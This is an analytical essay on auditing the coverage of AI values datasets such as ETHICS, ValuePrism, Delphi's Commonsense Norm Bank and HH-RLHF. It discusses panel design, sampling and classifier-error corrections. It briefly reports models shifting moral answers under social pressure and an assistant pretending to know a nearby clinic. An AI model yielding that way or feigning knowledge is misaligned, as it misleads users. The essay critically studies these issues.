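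For a values dataset, comprehensibility matters most where people supply the labels. Interviews with a few annotators could show whether they understand a word such as "helpful" the same way. The people concerned also include those affected by the model's advice, even if they never use the model. A dataset about care for the elderly needs elderly reviewers as well as nurses and adult children.

### Who counts as an expert on morality

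The comparison with patients is limited because nobody has the same authority about whether an act is wrong as a patient has about how tired they feel. Choosing a panel for a values dataset is therefore partly a moral decision.

Philosophers can check whether a label follows from the theory or principle it is supposed to illustrate. They are also practised at noticing important differences between similar cases, such as a promise made freely and one made under threat. But a panel of utilitarians might reject examples that a panel of Kantians would approve. The profession also rewards interest in difficult puzzles, so philosophers may undervalue ordinary questions about housework or gossip.

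Psychologists and other social scientists know how people interpret moral questions and how the wording can mislead them. The Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Measuring Morality* based its survey items on consultation with sociologists, psychologists and linguists. That panel is sensible for studying what people think, but would be a weaker choice for a dataset meant to teach justified values. Psychologists' own lists of moral concerns have also had serious gaps, as Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg showed.

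The strongest reason to include affected groups is that they know situations outsiders don't think of. A panel of doctors might cover consent and confidentiality thoroughly but never consider how it feels to have relatives discuss your care as if you weren't in the room. However, affected people also have an interest in the answer. Tenants and landlords are both affected by evictions and may want different examples in the dataset. Some of those affected, such as infants, animals and people with advanced dementia, can't join a panel, so somebody else has to speak for them.

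Members of the public have a claim to rate the items because they will live with the model's behaviour, and if a dataset is meant to record what people value, their judgments are what it should measure. But it is hard to decide how to count their votes. If 30% of a population regard mourning customs as a moral matter, the chance that at least nine of ten randomly chosen panellists will agree is about 1 in 7,000, so a rule requiring nine votes would almost always exclude the topic. A random panel of ten would also have about a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Developers would need 59 randomly chosen people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of that group.

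### Choosing and reporting a panel

The best solution is to ask different groups different questions. Philosophers can check labels against stated principles, members of the public can do the sorting test, and affected groups can judge whether scenarios are realistic. Everyone on the panel, including social scientists, should say what is missing. Voting is a reasonable way to decide whether an example is relevant, but the developer should investigate a gap if even one panellist explains it well, because that person may be the only one with the relevant experience.

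Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts, and COSMIN's minimum of seven applies to each group separately. These minimums are for rating items, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a diverse panel. Developers should include people who are likely to disagree with the dataset's authors, and recruit them while their suggestions can still change the domain.

Developers should publish each group's ratings separately. A CVI of 0.60 from five philosophers and five patients could mean that three people in each group approved an item, or that all five philosophers and only one patient did. Readers also need to know how the developers recruited the panel, how many people refused, what instructions and labels the panellists saw, and which topics the panellists said were missing. If the developers decided not to add one of those topics, they should explain why.

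Psychologists often fall short of this standard themselves. Colquitt and colleagues examined 56 articles that introduced new scales in four leading journals on management and work psychology between 2010 and 2016. Only one omitted information about reliability, but 33 reported no check of content. Thirteen used parts of the sorting or rating methods, most commonly with a panel of three.

### When the dataset is too large to rate

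If ten people spent 30 seconds on each of the 130,000 scenarios in ETHICS, they would need nearly 11,000 hours in total, but a random sample is enough to estimate what share are relevant. If a panel rates 400 randomly chosen scenarios and finds 360 relevant, the share in the full dataset is probably between 87% and 93%.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare content. A topic with 100 examples among 130,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 400. Even if a sample of that size contains no harmful or badly mislabelled examples, up to about 0.75% of the dataset, or nearly 1,000 examples, could still have the problem (at 95% confidence).

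A stratified sample deals with part of this. The developer sorts the whole dataset into the cells of the blueprint, by keyword or with a language model, then draws perhaps 20 examples from each cell, or all of them if the cell has fewer. With 24 occupied cells, the panel would rate at most 480 examples. Ten ratings for each example would make 4,800 ratings, which would take 40 people an hour at 30 seconds a rating.

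The developer should weight each cell's results by its size when combining them. If 95% of examples are relevant in a cell of 10,000 and 50% in a cell of 100, the overall figure is 94.6%, not the simple average of 72.5%. The developer should still publish the separate figures, because the overall figure doesn't show that half the examples in the small cell are irrelevant. The developer should also sample the examples that fitted no cell, as they may belong to a category that the taxonomy lacks.

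A topic missing from a sample may still appear in the full dataset. Panellists who judge completeness should see the counts for every cell, and the developer should search all the data for each topic the panellists believe is missing. The search must cover more than obvious keywords, since a scenario about filial duty may mention only a son who keeps putting off a phone call.

### Language models as raters

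Language models can easily read 130,000 examples, so it is useful to know how well they do a panel's job. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) compared ten psychology graduate students with five models on two personality questionnaires. Both measure the same five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The Big Five Questionnaire (BFQ) describes behaviour, while the Big Five Inventory (BFI) uses short descriptions such as "talkative".

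The students rated how necessary each item was for measuring each trait, and the researchers assigned the item to the trait with the most favourable ratings. The models represented each item as an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers calculated each item's average similarity to the other items belonging to each trait and assigned it to the trait with the highest average. They compared both sets of assignments with the questionnaires' official scoring.

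| Rater | BFQ: items matched correctly | BFI: items matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten students | 84% | 72% |
| Best model for that questionnaire | 80% | 97.5% |
| Other four models | 64–72% | 75–82.5% |

Milano and colleagues conclude that people are better at interpreting behaviour and models are better at short descriptions of traits. The study offers little evidence for the first claim, because it used only 50 of the BFQ's 132 items and the students beat the best model by just two items. The paper's text gives the students 82% on the BFQ, but its figures for the five traits average 84%. The BFI result is more striking, since every model outperformed the students. However, the best model on the BFI had learned from people's answers to other personality questionnaires, and it did worse than the students on the BFQ.

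The two tasks also differed. When a model placed an item, the calculation used the correct grouping of all the other items, while the students had to rely on their understanding of the traits. All five models were versions of MPNet, a small model from 2020, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the much stronger models of 2026 could rate items directly.

Milano and colleagues suggest that such methods could find gaps in a test's coverage, but their experiment only measured whether models put existing items in the right group. If a dataset had 100 items about theft and none about cruelty, each theft item would be very similar to the other 99, and the calculation wouldn't show that cruelty was missing. Models are better suited to doing a first sort of a large dataset, provided that people check a sample from every cell. A developer could also ask a current model, preferably one that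 didn't help to write the data, to list missing topics, and show that list to the panellists after they have written their own.

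## What reviewers found in datasets of moral judgments

Reviewers have applied some of these checks to ETHICS, ValuePrism and the Commonsense Norm Bank. The Commonsense Norm Bank was the training data for Delphi, a system that gave a moral verdict on whatever people typed into it. The three datasets date from 2020 to 2023, and the companies that make today's leading chat assistants describe training on different material. But researchers still use these datasets, and the people who built them published enough detail for outsiders to check the work.

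### Five kinds of clear case

Hendrycks and colleagues divided ETHICS into five parts. An example stayed in the dataset only if enough other people gave the same answer as its author.

| Part | Question for the model | Examples | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying they deserve something? | 27,000 | 4 of 5 workers |
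| Deontology (duties) | Is this excuse reasonable, or is this a real duty of the role? | 25,000 | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Does this person's behaviour show this trait? | 38,000 | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant? | 23,000 | a majority of 7 workers |
| Commonsense morality | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 22,000 | 4 of 5 workers, or 95% of votes on Reddit |

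Under deontology, for example, a teacher has a duty to give students feedback but not to cook their dinner. Under utilitarianism, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent capsule.

English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They often wrote near-identical scenarios with different answers so that a model couldn't succeed just by spotting certain words. For example, one customer returns the extra change a clerk gave her, and another knowingly keeps it. About 11,000 longer examples came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

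The researchers wanted to test basic moral knowledge, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual Reddit posts. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. They kept about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split almost evenly, and checked whether models trained on the clear cases were less certain about these. The best of three models gave a split post a higher uncertainty score than a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were small by today's standards, but the result is consistent with the concern that training only on clear cases doesn't teach a model to recognise hard ones.

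To see whether the labels depended on culture, the researchers asked ten workers in India to relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set. The majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that unfamiliar idioms explained many of the mismatches. The labels therefore seem to depend little on culture. However, the Indian workers judged only scenarios that Western workers had written and agreed on, and nobody asked them which moral issues the scenarios left out. Writing the dataset from scratch in another country, as a Japanese team did, is a better test for cultural differences.

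### Two philosophers relabel ETHICS

*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) reports a review in which the two researchers relabelled 100 randomly chosen examples from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts. They disagreed with the existing label on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian examples and 8% of the deontology examples needed more context, and that a model could answer 18% of the deontology examples just by knowing what is physically impossible. In an invented example of this last problem, someone refuses to post a letter because she is on the moon. Her excuse would be correctly labelled unreasonable, but the example teaches nothing about duties. At 18%, the whole deontology part would have about 4,500 such examples, although with a sample of 100 the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 27%.

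The 19% figure is harder to interpret. Both reviewers trained as academic philosophers, and they consider their labels more expert than the crowdworkers'. Their training helps them judge whether an example tests a duty, but it gives them no special authority on which situation a typical American would find more pleasant, which is what the workers had to decide. They also don't report how often they agreed with each other, or whether they saw the existing labels first. Still, the utilitarian part had the weakest filter. If workers answered at random, a majority of seven would back the writer's ranking of a utilitarian pair half the time, while at least four of five would back the writer's label on a deontology example only about one time in five. Some bad utilitarian labels probably got through, and a larger panel that couldn't see the existing labels could estimate how many.

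Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the examples don't separate the theories they are named after. The deontology part tests whether a model recognises rules and obligations, the virtue part whether it recognises character traits, and the utilitarian part whether it recognises pleasure. But rule utilitarians also want people to keep their promises. They differ from Kant in their reason, because they choose rules by the consequences of following them. Utilitarians can also value honesty as a trait that does good, whereas virtue ethicists treat good character as fundamental. A verdict on an excuse, given without reasons, is compatible with all of these theories. The utilitarian part also equates well-being with pleasure, a view many utilitarians reject.

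A dataset would need either the reasons behind each verdict or cases on which the theories disagree to separate the theories. Many such cases are dilemmas, so the agreement filter would remove them, but a few might pass. For example, almost everyone would condemn a surgeon who killed a healthy patient to give the patient's organs to five others, and that verdict counts against the simplest form of utilitarianism.

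Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they set out to collect shared judgments, not to teach rival theories. They used the theories to draw attention to different moral considerations, including duties, character and happiness, which is a sensible way to keep 130,000 scenarios from all being about harm. On this reading, the objection is mostly to the names, but the names still matter to anyone judging coverage. A developer who saw 25,000 examples of "deontology" might expect a model to learn Kant's ban on using people merely as a means, when it would actually learn which excuses and job duties a group of crowdworkers found reasonable.

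The reviewers suggest the MFQ-2 as a more promising starting point because psychologists tested it across cultures, but it has no scale for honesty.

### What people notice in a finished list

Sorensen and colleagues selected ValuePrism's 31,000 situations from 1.3 million queries that visitors typed into Delphi's public demo. GPT-4 then generated roughly seven values, rights or duties for each situation, at a total cost of $1,043.80.

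People trying out a moral machine don't necessarily ask about problems in their own lives. When the researchers grouped similar situations, the largest cluster had 732 about stealing bread or other food to relieve hunger. The next largest had 81 about giving to charity, and others had 77 about killing or saving mosquitoes, 68 about killing a bear and 64 about ignoring a phone call. The paper on Delphi uses the bear and the phone call as examples, so some visitors may have been varying examples they had seen.

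Three crowdworkers checked GPT-4's answers for each of about 3,000 situations. They unanimously approved 91% of the entries, which is the stricter version of the scale-level CVI. This isn't strong evidence that they agreed about which entries were good, because individual workers approved 97% of entries, and three people who each rejected 3% at random would also unanimously approve 91% (0.97³ ≈ 0.91). Their agreement beyond chance was close to zero, with a kappa of 0.04. As the researchers point out, kappa is often low when nearly everything gets the same rating, so this doesn't undermine the high average. But the workers seldom objected to the same entries, so their ratings are a poor guide to which ones are bad.

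The same workers could report missing values, rights or duties, and did so 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that people found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. The researchers had also noticed that GPT-4's lists were often broader than their own. But the form also made it easy to leave gaps unreported, because workers had to answer two yes-or-no questions about every entry, or about 14 per situation, whereas reporting a gap meant ticking an optional box and writing an explanation.

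In a second study, the researchers asked 613 Americans from varied backgrounds whether they had any perspective that was missing from the list. The participants agreed with 81% of the entries but reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, more than 80 times the earlier rate of 0.35%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because having a personal opinion is different from spotting a value that GPT-4 should have listed. Many people also wrote only "Yes", or something as vague as "do what is correct". So 30% probably overestimates the gaps, but it still gives good reason to doubt the earlier rate.

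The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. But their tables include only two Muslims, three Hindus and 14 people aged 65 or over, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

They also asked workers to compare GPT-4's lists for 200 situations with those of Kaleido, their own smaller model. A version of Kaleido that averaged 11 entries to GPT-4's seven won 86% of the comparisons on completeness. People who rarely name a missing value may therefore recognise one when they see it. Length alone probably explains part of the result, because Kaleido also won 81% of these comparisons when the researchers switched off its filter for irrelevant entries.

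Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches in ValuePrism for all but one, protection from interference with privacy. But ValuePrism does contain a right to privacy, for instance in an entry about declaring income to the tax office, so their search must have missed it. Some of the matches were loose. For example, they counted "the right to freedom" as a match for the right to an international order that makes all the other rights possible. A right also counted as covered if just one of the 218,000 entries matched it. The researchers don't claim that ValuePrism is comprehensive.

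### Planting gaps on purpose

The 0.35% rate could mean either that GPT-4's lists are nearly complete or that people who read a finished list seldom think beyond it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first group would see only the situation and write down everything that matters morally. The second would see GPT-4's list and be required to say whether anything was missing. The third would answer the same question about a list from which the researcher had secretly deleted an important entry. A separate panel would judge whether each suggestion was relevant and new, without knowing which group it came from.

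The deletions measure how well people notice gaps. If people report a proportion $d$ of the deleted entries, and readers of the complete GPT-4 lists report a real gap in a proportion $r$ of them, then the share of lists with a gap is roughly

$$g = \frac{r}{d}$$

If $r$ is 0.35%, about 0.7% of lists have a gap when people notice half the deleted entries, and 35% do when they notice one in a hundred. The formula will tend to underestimate this share. GPT-4 generated the deleted entries, so they are likely to be more obvious than the ones it never generated.

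The people who write before seeing a list provide a second estimate of how complete GPT-4's lists are. If the lists are complete, these people should rarely think of anything relevant that GPT-4 left out. If they often do, while people who read the finished lists report nothing missing, then reading the list stops people from thinking further. All three groups should include people of different ages, religions and countries, since the experiment can't reveal a concern that none of the participants have.

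### 1.7 million examples, mostly from one source

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined five existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million examples, and used most of them to train a system called Delphi. Delphi judged that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. On unseen examples from the same collection, it was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

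About 87% of the examples come from one dataset, Social Chemistry, so coverage is narrower than these numbers suggest. Crowdworkers wrote its 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am, in response to Reddit posts, an advice column and short stories. Jiang and colleagues turned these rules into about 1.45 million examples by rephrasing them as questions, adding context and reversing verdicts. Another 9% of the examples come from Moral Stories, whose writers started from rules in Social Chemistry, and just over 1% come from ETHICS. Rewording helps a model handle different phrasings but doesn't add moral issues, so an auditor should count the underlying rules instead of the examples.

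Within weeks of Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the model's data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Some of Delphi's answers were health advice, such as that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", or religious rules, such as that Mormons should not drink coffee. This mixing is construct-irrelevant variance, and adding more examples of the same kind would not remove it. The critics also found no evidence about the age, gender or background of the workers who judged Delphi's answers, although Jiang and colleagues had called their data diverse. Available information about the source datasets suggested that contributors were mostly white Americans. The critics thought many of their objections also applied to ETHICS, although its builders had at least stated a moral perspective for each part.

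Talat and colleagues also rejected the idea of deriving ethics from average opinion. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Nobody can check a moral verdict that way, and in some parts of Europe, where most people are prejudiced against Roma, the average opinion would reflect that prejudice. The critics objected that Delphi's verdicts were prescriptive and argued that nobody could debate with the system or hold it to account.

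In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain that they only want to describe people's moral common sense. They cite an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgments, and they accept his later view that principles of justice should correct widely shared beliefs. This is partly why they had included data about racist and sexist posts. The revision also reports what is known about the source datasets' annotators and adds a philosopher, Regina Rini, as an author.

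This reply doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a description of moral opinion has to specify whose opinion it is, and "it's bad" doesn't. Delphi could have output a prediction that most of a particular group of American crowdworkers would disapprove. That would have been descriptive, so Talat and colleagues go too far in treating any model that predicts moral judgments as prescriptive. But it would also have made it hard to ignore who was in the group. Calling the dataset a "moral textbook" adds to the confusion, because a textbook is supposed to be correct.

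The two sides later discussed the dispute in a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023). Jiang gave an example of how averaging hides disagreement. If one person approves of lying to protect a friend's feelings and another condemns it, the average is neutral, the same as for wearing a blue shirt. ValuePrism avoids this by keeping the competing values separate.

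### Use in 2025 and 2026

*Add values and stir*, teaching material from a Stanford course, cites Delphi as an example of how supervised learning might lead to moral agency. ValuePrism, through Kaleido, shaped the vocabulary of values that Ye and colleagues built in 2025. Researchers still use ETHICS as an answer key, so its flaws could affect new findings.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond when told that experts or most people favour a particular answer. On factual questions, models were on average 1.58 times as likely to follow this pressure towards the right answer as away from it. On questions from ETHICS, the ratio was 1.04, and the researchers concluded that models can't tell helpful moral pressure from harmful moral pressure.

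However, before any pressure the models matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time on questions with two options, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, whereas in 2023 Sorensen and colleagues had reported 80.3% for ChatGPT on the commonsense part of ETHICS. GPT-4o is unlikely to know less about everyday morality than ChatGPT did, so the low scores may come from errors in the labels or from how Kim and Flanigan converted the examples into two-option questions. If the resulting answer key were effectively random, pressure towards the "right" answer would be no different from pressure towards the "wrong" one, and the ratio would be close to 1 however good the models' moral judgment was. The researchers repeated part of their analysis using only questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, but this would keep any question where the models agreed and the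 key was wrong. Asking people to answer a few hundred of the converted questions would show whether the key was sound.

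## Counting which values appear in preference datasets

ETHICS and ValuePrism state the moral content of each example, so reviewers can check it. A preference pair in HH-RLHF records only which of two replies a worker chose. To find out which values the dataset contains, researchers have to label the conversations and count the labels. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) did this for HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Justice and rights were the least common values in all three, but this result is harder to interpret.

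### Seven categories from nine journals

Obi and colleagues took their categories from academic philosophy and neighbouring fields. They searched nine journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, for "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They rejected 1,623 as not meaningfully relevant to values in AI and removed several hundred more that were duplicates, inaccessible or not research articles, which left 120. They labelled each article with the value it discussed most, then grouped the values into seven categories. They acknowledge that the list is mainly Western.

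Five researchers at an American university then labelled 6,501 randomly chosen items from HH-RLHF, giving each item one category. In an earlier test, all five had labelled the same 200 items, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of coders. That is high, but if those 200 items resembled the full sample, only about six concerned justice, the rarest category. The score is therefore weak evidence that the coders agreed about justice.

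The researchers used four fifths of the labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to do the same job, and the remaining fifth to test it. They report an F1 score for each category, which combines precision (how many of the items given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the items that deserve a label get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

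| Category | Typical contents | Share of hand-labelled items | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | facts for immediate use, such as directions | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | deeper understanding, skill | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | obeying the law, avoiding harm, confidentiality | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | courtesy, restraint, modesty | 7.61% | 0.808 |
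| Empathy and helpfulness | compassion, kindness, generosity | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | health, happiness, security | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | fairness, autonomy, dignity | 3.12% | 0.883 |

Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for empathy and well-being to a shortage of examples, but overlap between the two values is a more likely cause. For instance, the coders put a request for help with anxiety around other people under empathy, although their definition of well-being includes mental health. Justice scored highest with about half as many examples as either, perhaps because words such as "slave" make conversations about it easier to recognise.

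### The shares in three datasets

The classifier then labelled all 169,352 pairs in HH-RLHF, once with the chosen reply and once with the rejected one. It also labelled 19,578 items from WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers from an OpenAI model that could search the web, and 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84% correct.

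| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data could be poorly prepared for work that requires ethical reasoning, such as medicine or law enforcement. For WebGPT and Alpaca, however, they gave the classifier only one answer to each question, so those figures can't show which values anyone preferred.

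In HH-RLHF, much of the pattern follows from the instructions to workers. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons from people asking for help or advice, and about 44,000 from people trying to provoke harmful replies. People asking for help naturally request information. About 20 workers also accounted for roughly 80% of the data, so the topics partly reflect what a small number of people in the United States thought to type.

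Most of the conversations about justice probably came from the workers who were trying to provoke the model. Obi and colleagues give the examples of a user who wants to buy a slave and one who sees no reason not to hit a dog. Such examples could teach a model to object when somebody announces a plan to violate a right, but they would give it little practice answering a tenant who asks whether a rent increase is fair.

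Each conversation also contains about four comparisons, so its subject counts several times. The 1.76% share for justice is about 2,980 pairs, but perhaps only 750 conversations.

### Whether the labels follow the subject or the choice

The justice label has a share of 1.76% among both chosen and rejected replies, and the shares for knowledge differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If workers had tended to reward justice, that label should be more common among chosen replies. The labels therefore seem to reflect the subject of the conversation, which is the same for both replies, rather than the value that the worker rewarded.

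The classifier's design may have made this result almost inevitable. The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the final reply. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that this shared part averages about 155 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the final replies about 70. Obi's classifier read at most 128 tokens. If it kept the beginning of each text, as such programs normally do, it would not have reached the final reply in a conversation of average length.

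The human coders had no such limit, but their labels also seem to follow the subject of the conversation. In one conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant's chosen reply suggests changing the definition of a woman. The coders put this under civility and tolerance, along with a conversation in which the assistant declines to compare Latinos to animals. Obi and colleagues rightly cite the reply about women as evidence that the preferred data contains unethical content. But a developer who relied on the label would count that reply as an example of tolerance when it teaches the opposite.

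Totals can be equal even when the labels within pairs differ, for example if 500 pairs had justice only in the chosen reply and another 500 had it only in the rejected one. An auditor should therefore publish how often the two labels in a pair differ, and in which direction. Anyone could calculate this for HH-RLHF, because Obi and colleagues released their labels.

Noisy choices could also make the two sets look alike. Bai's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the sets do differ when researchers label features of the replies that a count of subjects would miss. In *SEAL* (2024), chosen replies in HH-RLHF were helpful more often than rejected ones (78.2% against 70.3%), and were less likely to breach privacy (0.6% against 1.2%) or be discriminatory (1.3% against 2.4%).

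Even so, most pairs offered workers little choice between values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared the positions that chosen and rejected replies took on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and found very small differences in most HH-RLHF pairs. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that the replies differ in features such as whether they give direct advice, deflect the question or refuse a harmful request. A developer can use Obi's counts to see which subjects the dataset includes, but needs other methods to find out what it teaches about them.

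### Whether information seeking is a moral value

Just over two thirds of the hand-labelled items fall into the two categories about information and knowledge. Neither category is among Schwartz's ten core values, as *MoVa* (2025) lists them. The closest value is self-direction, which includes thinking for oneself and exploring.

Obi and colleagues reply that Schwartz described people's motives in general, whereas they wanted a list suited to AI systems, which process information. This is partly right, since knowledge can matter morally. A doctor who stops reading new research, for example, may harm patients. But the definition of information seeking describes what a user wants, such as directions to the airport or a recipe for the ingredients in the fridge, and a model doesn't need to be taught to value those things. The category's sources are also surprising, because at least four of the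 seven articles cited for it are about utilitarianism or related theories, which judge acts by their consequences.

When a user asks for information, the moral question is usually how the assistant answers. In one of Obi's examples, a user asks for the closest place to get a flu vaccine, and the assistant names a clinic in Binghamton, New York, without knowing where the user is. The label "information seeking" describes the request accurately but doesn't record that the assistant pretended to know the answer. None of the seven categories is specifically about honesty, although duty and accountability includes integrity and trustworthiness. This gap matters particularly for HH-RLHF, because Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but found that the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

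One solution is to set factual questions aside. Bhatia and colleagues did this when choosing questions to test models. They kept questions that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, and dropped those that don't, such as what the current immigration rate is. If an auditor removed both information categories from Obi's hand-labelled sample, 2,099 items would remain. Justice's share would rise from 3.12% to 9.7%, though it would still come last, and duty would make up 29.5%. But this would also remove the vaccine question, so an auditor should report the shares with and without these categories.

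### The cost of one label per item

The coders put the question about flu vaccines under information seeking and one about the fastest way to lose ten pounds under well-being, though both are practical questions about health. In the conversation about hitting a dog, the assistant points out that hurting dogs is illegal, so duty would also have been a reasonable label. The coders' high agreement doesn't show that the other categories were irrelevant.

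When each item gets only one label, values that often matter but are seldom the main concern will look rare. Suppose fairness and safety each matter in 10% of conversations, but fairness is the main concern in a third of the conversations where it matters and safety in two thirds. Fairness would then be the label for 3.3% of conversations and safety for 6.7%. Other datasets, such as ValuePrism, allow several labels. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) lists another, ValueEval, with 18,000 annotations on 5,300 texts. Assigning several labels takes longer, and coders may disagree about when a value is too minor to include.

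These choices can affect later work. For example, *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses Obi's labels as the value categories for HH-RLHF when it tests a method of training models on subjective judgments.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can be right most of the time and still give a badly wrong count for a rare category. Suppose the true share of justice items is $\pi$. The classifier's sensitivity, $Se$, is the proportion of justice items it finds, which is the same as recall. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the proportion of other items that it correctly leaves out of the category. The share it reports, $p$, combines the justice items it finds with the other items it wrongly includes:

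$$p = Se \times \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct a language model's judgments of whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so it would report about 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. The researchers treated any reported share below that as zero.

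Obi and colleagues give neither figure for their classifier. The table below shows how the reported 1.76% would change at different levels of specificity, assuming the classifier found 85% of justice items.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share for justice |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.07% |
| 99.9% | 1.96% |
| 99.5% | 1.49% |
| 99% | 0.90% |
| 98% | 0 |

A classifier with 98% specificity sounds excellent, but its false positives alone could account for every justice label in HH-RLHF.

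If 3.12% of the test items were about justice, as in the whole hand-labelled sample, the published F1 score of 0.883 implies that the classifier's sensitivity was at least 79% and its specificity at least 99.1%. The combinations of sensitivity and specificity that fit this score give a corrected share between 0.9% and 2.2%. Classifier error, as measured in the test, therefore doesn't explain why the hand count was as high as 3.12%. Ordinary sampling error in the hand count, about 0.4 percentage points either way, doesn't explain it either.

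Several explanations remain possible. The test had only about 40 justice items, so the F1 score is uncertain. The classifier may have done worse on the full dataset than on the test, or the hand-labelled sample may not have been typical. Until someone labels a new random sample, a reasonable estimate is that justice is the main subject of roughly 1% to 3% of HH-RLHF.

The figure of 0.04% for WebGPT, or about eight items, is even less certain. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag more than eight items. The true share could also be higher, because the classifier was trained on crowdworkers' chats and might not recognise justice in a different kind of question. The formula can't recover items that a classifier never flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge reported no faults in a batch of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23, so the corrected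 share was zero or less.

The correction also depends on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) classified Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and lowered its estimate of the share that were educational from 23.3% to 19.5% after comparing the model's labels with an agreed set. Using one annotator's labels as the standard would have given 12.7%, and using the other's would have given 24.0%. Auditors of moral categories should therefore repeat the correction for each coder. They should also include uncertainty about the error rates in the final range. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling both the models' answers and the labelled examples used to measure the classifier's errors.

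For very rare subjects, it is better to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. At a prevalence near one in a thousand, almost any classifier would produce more false positives than true positives. The researchers screened the reports and applied the correction only to those that passed. In the sample they checked from that group, 78.2% were real cases. They then added an estimate of how many cases the screen had missed.

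An auditor of HH-RLHF could do something similar with a broad search for words about rights and unfairness. Suppose the search returns 10,000 pairs, and readers judge half of a random sample of them to be about justice, which suggests a total of 5,000. If the readers then find five more in a random 1,000 of the remaining pairs, the search probably missed about 800, bringing the total to 5,800, or 3.4% of the dataset. Most of the uncertainty would come from estimating the missed pairs from only five examples, since the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 1,900.

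### Estimating how many values are still unseen

Even perfect labelling can't find a value that isn't on the list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey part of a forest, and they estimate how many species they have missed from the number they saw only once. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) explains that researchers can estimate the frequency of a species fairly well once they have seen it several times. Species seen only once are likely to be a random selection from the many rare ones that a survey could easily miss.

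To apply this to values, coders have to name them in their own words. Suppose they read 1,000 reports of moral problems, name the main value in each and merge the synonyms. They end up with 60 values, of which 12 appeared once and six appeared twice. If $f_1$ is the number of values seen once and $n$ is the number of reports, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{12}{1000} = 98.8\%$$

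So about 98.8% of all reports in the source are about values the coders have already found. The method needs no assumption about how common each species is (*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, 2013).

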